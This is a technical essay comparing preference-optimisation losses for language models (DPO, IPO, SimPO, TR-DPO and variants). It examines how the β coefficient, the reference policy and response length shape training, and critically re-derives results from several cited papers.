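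I find this convincing as a description of the two optima, but less convincing as a prediction about real training runs. The paper has no experiment on the reward-model argument, and it acknowledges that stopping early also regularises DPO. Language model training usually stops early. In *AdaDPO*, for example, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained on about 60,000 pairs for one epoch in batches of 128, which is roughly 470 updates. A network also shares parameters between pairs, so opposite labels on similar pairs have partly the same effect as repeated labels on one pair. Even if the optimal margins are infinite, a short run may end long before the margins get large.

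### Identity Preference Optimization

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to change the objective so that even unanimous labels give a finite margin. They start from a general family of objectives:

maximise E[ Ψ( p(τ ≻ τ′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here τ comes from the policy in training, τ′ comes from the policy μ that generated the responses in the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(p) = logit(p) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The logit has no upper limit and grows steeply as p approaches 1, so raising p from 99% to 99.33% increases it as much as raising p from 50% to 60%.

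Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead. A response's reward is then its win rate g(τ), the average probability that a rater prefers it to a response from μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1. The algebra from the DPO derivation gives the optimal margin between any two responses:

h\* = [ g(τ) − g(τ′) ] / β

The natural next step is to fit h to the right-hand side by least squares, but nobody knows the win rates. Azar and colleagues show that a single label can replace their difference. Let I be 1 if the rater prefers τ and 0 otherwise. When τ and τ′ are independent draws from μ, these two losses differ only by a constant:

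E[ ( h − (g(τ) − g(τ′))/β )² ] and E[ ( h − I/β )² ]

Expanding both squares and comparing the terms that contain h shows why. Here h is u(τ) − u(τ′), where u is a response's log-ratio. Both E[h · I] and E[h · (g(τ) − g(τ′))] equal E[(2g(τ) − 1) · u(τ)], because the average win rate of μ against itself is one half.

Each labelled pair contributes twice, once in the order (τ⁺, τ⁻) with I = 1 and once in reverse with I = 0. Reversing the order turns h into −h, which makes no difference once squared. The average of the two terms is

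½ (h − 1/β)² + ½ h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is constant, which leaves

L_IPO(θ) = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ]

In the general template from the first section, this is f(z) = (z − 1)² with z = 2βh, up to a constant factor.

For the example pair at β = 0.1, the target is 5 and the raw margin is 0.9, so the loss is (0.9 − 5)², or about 16.8. A policy that reached the target would make τ⁺ about 7.4 times as probable as τ⁻, whereas under the reference policy it is 0.05 times as probable. At β = 0.5, the target is 1. The example policy's margin is just below that, and training would reduce it if it rose above 1, even though τ⁻ is still about 7.4 times as probable as τ⁺ at a margin of 1.

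The derivation assumes that both responses come from the same source. If a dataset pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, the loss still pulls every margin towards 1/(2β), but minimising the loss no longer maximises the win rate.

### IPO on bandit problems

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which the policy picks one of a few actions and there is no prompt. With two actions, unanimous preferences and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policies can be calculated directly from the formulas. DPO's optimal policy chooses the preferred action 100% of the time, whatever the value of β. IPO's chooses it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 62% at β = 1.

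They then trained policies over three actions, a, b and c, for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. The first dataset had one label for each pair, with a beating b, b beating c, and a beating c. For every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always chose a. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large.

The other two results are harder to accept as printed. In the second dataset, a beats b once, b beats a once, and c appears in no comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignores the reference policy here too and drives the probability of an action with no wins to zero. But neither loss depends on the probability of an action that appears in no comparison. The result would make sense if c had lost to b, so perhaps the paper left out a comparison.

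The last test has four actions. Action 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beats action 2 99% of the time but loses to action 3 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO picked action 4 and DPO picked action 1, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. However, when all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank actions by their total wins, and action 4 has the most, so DPO's exact optimum would also favour action 4. The difference must therefore come from the sampling or the optimisation.

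The first dataset alone shows the main result, that β controls IPO's final policy but has no effect on DPO's. None of these tests involves a language model, and training runs for 18,000 steps on three comparisons, which is far more than a single epoch.

### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

SLiC's hinge loss handles unanimous labels in a third way, by becoming flat once the raw margin reaches 1/β. This is why Hugging Face describes β as the reciprocal of the margin for this loss. The table shows the raw margin that minimises each of the three losses at β = 0.1, given the share of raters who prefer τ⁺.

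| Share preferring τ⁺ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 10 or more | 5 |

The hinge loss has the same optimum for a bare majority as for near-unanimity. The other two distinguish between weak and strong preferences, but only if the data contain several labels for the same pair or for similar ones. If each pair has only one label and no similar pairs in the data, every pair is in the bottom row.

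The losses also differ in how strongly they push the margin as h changes. Here each loss's slope is given relative to its slope at h = 0, again with β = 0.1. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down.

| Raw margin h | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.99 | 1 | 11 |
| −10 | 1.46 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 (example pair) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0 | −2 |
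| 30 | 0.09 | 0 | −5 |

The top row shows what happens when a label is wrong and the policy strongly favors the other trajectory. The squared loss pushes the policy toward the wrong label eleven times as hard as at the start, and this push grows without limit as the policy's preference strengthens. The logistic loss never pushes more than twice as hard as at the start. IPO therefore limits the damage from a wrong label that the policy can fit easily, but is more sensitive to one that is hard to fit.

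Another way to get a finite optimum is to keep the logistic loss and train towards a probability below 1. Khorasani and colleagues included such a method, Margin Matching Preference Optimization, among their baselines. It sets the target probability according to how strongly the raters preferred a response, on a scale of 1 to 3. In their setup the targets were 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%, which at β = 0.05 correspond to raw margins of 44, 88 and 132. The method won between 44.5% and 49.1% of comparisons against DPO, so it did no better. But 150 updates may be too few to reach margins that large, in which case the finite targets had little effect.

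### Values in use and measured sensitivity

For losses that sum over tokens, the most common default for β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used this value with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, except in summarisation, where they set β to 0.5. Hugging Face's trainer also defaults to a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the values to search for DPO. Losses that average over tokens need a much larger β because their margins are much smaller.

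Published sweeps do not agree on a best value of β, partly because they measure different things. On movie reviews, Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. These runs show a trade-off between the two, so the best β depends on how much divergence one will accept. For summarisation, they say they did not meaningfully tune β.

The clearest evidence that the best coefficient depends on the data comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*. They compared two versions of Anthropic's dialogue dataset: the original "low gap" version, in which both responses are often reasonable, and a "high gap" version, in which they replaced the dispreferred response with one from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. They trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their output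 to the dataset's preferred response.

On low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap data, a larger β tended to help. Wu and colleagues explain that a small β allows large updates, which are useful on informative pairs but lead to overfitting on easy ones. This fits the arithmetic above. When one source wrote all the preferred responses and another all the dispreferred ones, a policy can separate them by style alone. The labels are then nearly unanimous, and a small β lets the margins keep growing.

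The effect of changing β depends on the learning rate and the length of training. While βh is small, the weight σ(−βh) stays close to 0.5 and the loss is nearly linear in h. Changing β then mostly rescales the gradient, and AdamW largely cancels that rescaling. In a short run with a low learning rate, small values of β should therefore give similar policies. In a longer run, the margins grow until they reach the region where the loss flattens, and β starts to matter. If a sweep finds that β = 0.01 beats β = 0.1, that result may not hold at other learning rates or training lengths.

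Chen and colleagues varied β and the learning rate together, training Llama 3 8B Instruct with four values of β from 0.005 to 0.1 and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. DPO's best combination raised the model's score from 28.5% before preference training to 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. They picked that combination using the same benchmark, so 46.4% is somewhat optimistic. All 16 runs lasted one epoch, so they didn't test the effect of training length.

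### Setting β per batch or per pair

If the best β depends on the data, one option is to adjust it during training. Wu and colleagues do this with the scaled margin M = β₀h, where β₀ is the usual fixed value:

β = β₀ · [ 1 + α · (M − M₀) ]

M₀ is a running average of M, and α is between 0 and 1. Pairs that the policy already separates well get a larger β, so their loss flattens sooner. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a pair whose M is 0.5 above M₀ gets β = 0.13.

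Wu and colleagues first applied the formula to each pair separately, which made training unstable. On a mixture with 40% high-gap data, the win rate was 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for a fixed β. They found that per-pair values widen the spread of margins. A more basic flaw is that β turns negative when M is more than 1/α below average. Training then pushes the pair in the wrong direction unless the code sets a floor on β.

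Averaging M over a batch makes such extremes rare. With one β per batch, the win rate on the same mixture was 34.9%. With only 10% high-gap data, it was 57.7%, compared with 50.2% for a fixed β. The full method also samples 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with typical margins. On the original dialogue data, it raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.8% to 48.7%, but adapting β without this filter reached only 43.5%. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, adapting β accounted for most of the gain. The win rate was 51.5% with DPO, 55.2% with adaptive β alone, and 57.1% with adaptive β and the filter.

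When Khorasani and colleagues reproduced β-DPO, it won only about 25% of comparisons against DPO with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 9% with an 8-billion-parameter one, whose responses were more than twice as long as DPO's. But their formula uses the raw margin h where Wu and colleagues use β₀h. With β₀ = 0.05, the reproduction's coefficient of 0.2 is equivalent to α = 4, far outside the intended range. This probably explains much of the failure, so I would not count these results as strong evidence against β-DPO.

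Khorasani and colleagues' own method learns one scale q for each prompt and uses

−log σ( (βh − m) / q )

where the target margin m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Suppose that labels for some prompts are noisier, so that logit(p) equals Δr/q and not Δr. Leaving m aside, plain DPO would settle at a margin of Δr/(qβ), too small for noisy prompts. Dividing by q restores the intended Δr/β. Since q depends only on the prompt, the term β log Z(x) still cancels.

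To estimate q, they train five pilot policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure the margins on the remaining fifth. A small network then predicts q from the prompt, with q kept between 0.5 and 2, so at β = 0.05 the effective coefficient β/q ranges from 0.025 to 0.1. The table gives win rates against DPO, scored by a separate reward model, on sets of 400 and 800 prompts. The constant-scale version has the same target margins but q = 1.

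| Model | Prompts | Constant scale | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 | 50.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 800 | 50.6% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 800 | 54.8% | 55.8% |

The learned scale helps the small model, but the gain of about one point on the larger model is well within the uncertainty. The larger model reused the scale from the small model's pilots, which may partly explain this. In a version that averages over tokens and has its own 8B pilots, the learned scale won 57.7% of direct comparisons with a constant scale. All of these results come from one random seed, and the pilots add five training runs. Khorasani and colleagues also note that q may reflect any error the pilots make, not just noise in the labels.

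*SP^2DPO* (2026) sets a fixed β for each pair before training, using annotations from a strong language model. The aim is for clear-cut pairs about safety or facts to influence the policy more than ambiguous pairs about style. A per-pair β is awkward for this because raising it increases a pair's influence early in training but reduces it later. Multiplying the pair's loss by a weight would change its influence without moving the margin at which the loss flattens.

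AdaDPO gives the two responses in a pair different coefficients. Chen and colleagues observe that when τ⁺ has probability 0.10 and τ⁻ has 0.02, the DPO loss is five times as sensitive to the probability of τ⁻ as to that of τ⁺. They compensate by multiplying the preferred response's β by a ratio that grows as the policy favours that response more, up to a ceiling of 2. In the version they tested, the ratio for the example pair is e^0.2, or 1.22. This raises the coefficient on the preferred log-ratio from 0.1 to 0.122 and leaves the dispreferred one at 0.1, so the scaled margin rises from 0.09 to 0.103.

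The motivation is debatable because, as Chen and colleagues note, DPO's gradients are already balanced with respect to log-probabilities. Unequal coefficients also prevent β log Z(x) from cancelling, so the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective. AdaDPO beat DPO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score in 13 of the 16 combinations, and its best score was 48.3%, against DPO's 46.4%. But in a separate test at β = 0.01, raising the ceiling from 2 to 2.5 lowered AdaDPO's score from 44.2% to 40.5%, a drop about twice as large as the gain in best score over DPO. The method therefore seems to replace some of the tuning of β with tuning of the ceiling.

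## What the reference policy contributes

The raw margin in DPO combines how the policy ranks a pair with how the reference policy ranks it. To separate the two, write the policy's log-likelihood gap as

G_θ = log π_θ(τ⁺) − log π_θ(τ⁻)

and let G_ref be the same gap under the reference policy. Then h = G_θ − G_ref, and the DPO loss for one pair becomes

−log σ( βG_θ − m ), where m = βG_ref

The reference policy adds a target margin to the plain likelihood contrast of Contrastive Preference Learning. The target differs for each pair and is negative whenever the reference policy assigns τ⁻ a higher likelihood than τ⁺. In the example pair, G_ref is −3 and G_θ is −2.1. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap of −0.21 exceeds the target of −0.3 by 0.09, which is the scaled margin from before.

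Yang and colleagues show that as β grows, the loss divided by β approaches max(0, G_ref − G_θ). In that limit, a pair stops contributing to the loss once the policy ranks it slightly better than the reference policy did, even if the policy still assigns the dispreferred trajectory a higher likelihood.

### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

Suppose the reference gap is −10 and training has produced a raw margin of +5. The policy's gap is then −5, so the dispreferred trajectory is still e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the preferred one under the policy. The loss has nevertheless fallen from 0.693 to 0.474 with β = 0.1, or to 0.079 with β = 0.5.

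*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. In its example, the reference gap is −3, the policy's gap is −1 and β is 1, which reduces the gradient weight to 0.12. With the more usual β = 0.1, the weight would be 0.45.

At that setting, a gap of −50 does far more harm than one of −3, as the earlier comparison showed. Long responses produce many large gaps. Yang and colleagues found that the reference gaps of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a standard deviation of 47 on a preference dataset.

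They also report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition that the optimal policy should favour the preferred response. But their average reward difference is only 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that would mean raters chose the preferred response 50.5% of the time, so the rewards are probably not on that scale. In that case, 45.5% is roughly the share of pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly. Yuan and colleagues found a similar share, about 45%, on UltraFeedback, even with a reference policy that had already gone through preference training.

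### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the dispreferred one. It differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs for which h is positive. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets.

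On one dataset with several votes per pair, two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. If training had reached the exact optimum for the true preference rates, they would have ranked about 99% correctly for typical values of β. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since preferred responses tend to be longer and therefore less likely. Dividing log-likelihood by length raised the two models' accuracy to 54% and 53%.

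To see how rankings change, Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dialogue data. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss reached its minimum. It mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss is at most −log σ(−βG_ref). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a reference gap of −10 and to 0.007 for a gap of −50. They conclude that even mild errors in the reference policy can be virtually impossible to correct, but the example with a gap of −10 does not support this. At a loss of 0.31, the gradient weight is still 0.27, more than half its initial value, so a longer run could well correct the ranking. Whether training reaches the required loss also depends on the learning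 rate, the number of updates and the other pairs.

A smaller β makes more rankings flip. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs:

| β | Accuracy of implicit reward | Ranking accuracy of policy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
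| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The model in the last row has the best ranking accuracy and the worst responses of any trained model in the table. With Tulu 2 7B, the same β gave a ranking accuracy of 68% and degenerate text. Liu and colleagues found that a small β concentrates very large probability changes on a small share of tokens, which may be why the responses get worse.

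Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single run. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to their starting point, then moved in opposite directions. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and the table supports them. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses it to follow training, because win rates take a lot of compute to measure, but treats it as a predictor of performance only within a certain KL range.

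### Raising negative target margins

If negative target margins are the problem, an obvious fix is to set them to zero. Yuan and colleagues do this in HyPO, which replaces G_ref with max(0, G_ref) and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. With the same starting model and settings, HyPO reached a ranking accuracy of 60.4%, compared with DPO's 55.9%, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons.

The full version also uses a stronger reference policy and adds a constant to the target margin. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3 models, and clipping alone accounts for 4.7 of those points. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, clipping pushes training harder towards the wrong answer when the label is wrong and the reference policy is right.

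Yang and colleagues also tested clipping, which scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for their own Constrained Preference Optimization. They used a newer judge for this test and reported no score from it for ordinary DPO trained from the uncorrupted model, so the result does not show that clipping hurts performance.

The method raises every target margin by 0.25 × (1/π_ref(τ⁺) + 1/π_ref(τ⁻)). This adds 106 for the example pair, and a raw margin would have to exceed 1,000 before the loss began to flatten. Real responses are far longer and less probable, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

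Yang and colleagues also corrupted the reference policy by first training it on dispreferred responses from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15% and 17%, and Constrained Preference Optimization scored between 24% and 28%. Training also started from the corrupted model, so DPO's low scores may be due as much to the bad starting point as to bad target margins.

### Losses without a reference policy

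Dropping the reference policy sets every target margin to zero, or to one constant. It also removes the factor π_ref from the optimal policy, which becomes proportional to exp(r/β). Two responses with equal reward then get equal probability, even if one is ordinary prose and the other is something the pretrained model would almost never write. Pretraining then influences the policy only through the initial weights, so something other than the reference policy has to preserve what the model learned.

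Two early methods use a supervised term, which trains the model to imitate preferred responses. SLiC-HF, the version of Sequence Likelihood Calibration for human feedback, combines this term with a hinge loss, and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) combines it with a logistic one:

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − G_θ) − λ log π_θ(τ⁺)

L_CPO = −log σ(βG_θ) − λ log π_θ(τ⁺)

Here δ is the required gap and λ sets the weight of imitation. This CPO is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' constrained method, which has the same initials. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), CPO's justification for removing the reference policy is an upper bound on the DPO loss.

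The supervised term's gradient with respect to log π(τ⁺) stays constant however wide the gap becomes. For the example pair with β = 0.1, CPO's contrast changes by 0.055 per unit of log π(τ⁺). With λ = 1 and both terms summed over tokens, the supervised term changes by 1, about 18 times as much. How strongly the supervised term restrains the policy therefore depends heavily on λ and on how the code averages over tokens.

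SimPO has no supervised term. It averages the log-likelihood over length, adds a constant target margin and usually trains with a low learning rate. Yuan and colleagues ran these methods alongside TR-DPO, a variant of DPO that updates the reference policy during training. The scores are length-corrected percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on public data beforehand, while "Instruct" models are the developers' own releases.

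| Starting model | SLiC-HF | CPO | SimPO | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 11.6 | 13.1 | 27.3 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32.4 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 35.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 19.8 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.7 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 |

Among the losses without a reference policy, SLiC-HF and CPO do worse than DPO in every comparison, while SimPO always does better, so the presence of a reference policy cannot explain these results. In a narrower comparison, Liu and colleagues removed the reference policy from DPO and changed nothing else. The resulting loss did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. With that β, DPO also beat ORPO, another reference-free loss with a supervised term, reversing the reported result. Some published wins over DPO may therefore reflect a poorly tuned β.

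### The failure of maximum-entropy RLHF

A loss without a reference policy corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness in place of the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether that objective also works when the policy generates its own training data. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and the reward

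r_φ(τ) − (β/T) · log π_θ(τ)

where T is the number of tokens. GPT-4o mini compared the results with human-written summaries.

Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, that rate led to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward kept rising while the summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, never improving on its starting point.

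With the entropy bonus, the policy moved steadily away from its starting point and the KL divergence between successive updates kept growing, whereas the KL penalty kept that divergence bounded. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this drift to the form of the bonus. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and so pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows as the policy's own responses become less likely, so drifting towards improbable text can earn more reward.

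The lower learning rate helped, but the entropy bonus did not. The smallest model did about as well without the bonus, and entropy rose in the runs that failed. Reversing the bonus's sign, so that the reward favoured predictable text, prevented failure in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶ but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Much tighter limits on each PPO-style update did not prevent failure in that model either. Each configuration had one random seed, so it could be chance that the middle model was, oddly, the least stable.

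Direct losses train on fixed pairs, which removes one cause of this failure, but SimPO can still overoptimise. On the same task with the 1-billion-parameter model, it overoptimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every target margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the problem worse. It trained well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. SimPO does not always need a low learning rate, however, since one published configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO does.

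Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in DPO the reference policy may mainly supply a bounded target margin, because the reference gap stayed within a narrow range during their DPO run. But they plotted batch averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between pairs. If the standard deviation across pairs were 47, as in Yang and colleagues' data, averages over 64 pairs would have a standard deviation of only about 6.

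### Updating the reference policy

TR-DPO keeps a reference policy but updates it during training to follow the policy being trained. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The soft update moves the reference policy's weights a fraction α of the way towards the current policy's after every step. The hard update replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy at fixed intervals.

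For the pair with a reference gap of −10 and a raw margin of +5, a hard update changes the reference gap to −5 and resets the raw margin to zero. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight returns from 0.38 to 0.5, and the policy now needs a raw margin of only 5 to rank the pair correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the stall under a fixed reference policy to a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss. DPO's loss contains no separate penalty, so the flattening of the logistic function is a better explanation.

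Updating the reference policy also weakens its constraint on the trained policy. If training reached the optimum before each hard update, the policy after k rounds would be proportional to the original reference policy times exp(kr/β), which is the optimum of a single round with β/k. The policy can therefore move much further from its starting point than it could with the same β and a fixed reference.

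Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this freedom is not necessarily harmful. In a small artificial task, DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the preferred ones more likely. On Reddit summarisation with Pythia 6.9B, updating the reference policy raised the win rate by 8.4% for DPO and 14.3% for IPO. On general benchmarks with Llama 3, the gains were 9.5 and 15.1 points, respectively. At equal KL divergence from the original policy, the updated versions also got higher quality ratings, so the benefit does not come only from a smaller β. Yuan and colleagues, a separate group, also found that TR-DPO outperformed DPO, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

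### Stronger and multiple reference policies

The reference policy does not have to be a copy of the model in training. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as reference policies and found that a stronger one helps only if it resembles the trained model, for example in architecture or pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues gained about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 by using a reference policy from the same family that had already been trained with SimPO.

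Combining several reference policies has worked less well. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, compared two ways of doing it. Multi-Direct Preference Optimization (MDPO) takes a weighted average of the DPO losses for each reference policy. Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO) first merges the reference policies into one:

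π̃_ref(τ) = 1 / Σ_k [ α_k / π_k(τ) ]

where π_k is the k-th reference policy and α_k its weight. This is a harmonic mean, so the lowest probability dominates. If two equally weighted policies give a response log-likelihoods of −6 and −10, the merged value is −9.3. With seven equal weights, it is never more than log 7, or 1.9, above the lowest, so on long responses the most pessimistic model largely sets the target margin.

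The original weighting scheme favours reference policies with a large absolute gap on a given pair. This gap is the same whichever response won, so the scheme does not use the label, although Wu and Echarghaoui objected that it does. They proposed four alternatives and trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, using seven reference policies with up to 14 billion parameters.

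On a safety dataset, six of the seven reference policies, each used alone in plain DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, MDPO with weights based on each reference policy's ranking accuracy on validation data was the one combination that came out ahead, but its lead was within the margin of error. The original scheme failed there within five batches because the gradients stopped being valid numbers, which Wu and Echarghaoui attribute to the longer responses.

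They conclude that the reference policy serves mainly as a check on coherence and that one is enough. However, they measured length-normalised ranking accuracy on test pairs and did not judge any generated text. Ranking accuracy does not capture coherence, as the degenerate Tulu model shows.

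## How length enters a summed log-ratio

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers than they did before training. Papers that attribute this to summing over tokens disagree about the sum's effect because they describe two different sums, which behave differently. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, describe a sum of log-likelihoods, which puts long responses at a disadvantage because every token makes a response less probable. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, and *SteadyThought* (2026) describe a sum of log-ratios. *Limite 1B* states that the summed margin grows with the number of tokens, and *SteadyThought* attributes DPO's sensitivity to length to contributions that accumulate token by token.

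### Sums without a reference policy

Each extra step lowers a trajectory's log-likelihood, which is why the preferred trajectory in the example pair scores −5.4 and the dispreferred one −3.3. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that tokens late in a response have higher log-probabilities on average than early ones, so they tend to lower the total by less.

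The handicap is small for six steps but large for text of ordinary length. Suppose two responses have 300 and 200 tokens, with a log-probability of −1 per token and β = 0.1. If the longer one won, the scaled margin starts at −10 and the gradient weight σ(−βh) is almost 1. If the shorter one won, the scaled margin starts at +10 and the weight is about 0.00005. Nearly all the training therefore comes from pairs in which the longer response won, and it raises the probability of those responses, so the policy comes to favour length even though the score penalises it.

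When Meng and colleagues trained a model on summed log-likelihoods, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood per token was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO. The model trained on sums also learned poorly from pairs in which the preferred response was shorter. CPO also contrasts summed log-likelihoods, and models trained with it wrote responses 50% longer on average than models trained with SimPO, which averages over tokens.

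### Sums with a reference policy

With a reference policy, every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, whatever the length, so neither response has a head start. After that, each step adds a small change that can have either sign. If training changes the log-probability of each preferred step by a and of each dispreferred step by b, the raw margin is

h = a · T⁺ − b · T⁻

The table gives this margin for the example pair and for the same pair with the lengths swapped.

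| Change per step (preferred, dispreferred) | 6 steps against 3 | 3 steps against 6 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1, −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when that response is shorter. Their claim fails in the first row, where the two responses move apart at the same rate and extra length on either side widens the margin. It holds when both responses become more likely together, as in the second row, or when the preferred one moves faster.

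Because the gradient is a sum over steps, a long pair also usually produces larger updates at first. It reaches the flat part of the loss sooner, since a pair 100 times as long as the example needs per-step changes of only 0.001 to reach the same margin. These effects concern the path of training. At the optimum, the raw margin is logit(p)/β regardless of length, and the telescoping argument for multi-step tasks also gave a plain sum with no correction for length.

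Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, which I don't think works. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities π(τ⁺) and π(τ⁻), and find that the less probable response has the larger derivative. In the example, the derivative for the preferred trajectory is e^2.1, or about 8, times as large as that for the dispreferred one. But this imbalance, which also motivated AdaDPO, disappears in the parameter update, where the two log-likelihoods have coefficients of equal size whatever the lengths.

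### Raters who prefer longer answers

The preference data may favour length even before training. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes DPO's verbosity to preferred responses that are systematically longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the length difference in two common datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and the Reddit summaries (TL;DR).

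| Dataset | Preferred, mean tokens | Dispreferred, mean tokens | Medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 and 51 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 and 34 |

The preferred responses are 5% to 8% longer than the dispreferred ones. Yet when Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on these data with DPO, its answers were about twice as long as those in the datasets. They tried β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers.

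A slight preference for length can make a policy's answers much longer. Suppose the reference policy stops with probability 1/80 at every token, so its answers average 80 tokens. Raters judge all answers equal except for a bonus of 0.00063 per token, so they would pick the longer of two answers that differ by 100 tokens only 51.6% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(0.00063 · T/β), where T is its length, and then normalises. The average rises to 89 tokens at β = 0.5 and to 160 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05, the bonus raises the probability of longer answers faster than the chance of stopping lowers it, so the average is finite only if length is capped.

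RLHF with an accurate reward model has the same optimum, so DPO's summed log-ratio does not cause this amplification. Real raters can prefer length much more strongly than the raters assumed in this calculation, which would increase the amplification at the optimum, but real training stops well short of that point.

### Answers longer than the training data

A third possible cause is that the policy generates answers of lengths for which training included few comparisons. This explanation fits the TL;DR summaries better than HH, because twice the average length is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in TL;DR but only about one in HH, where lengths vary widely.

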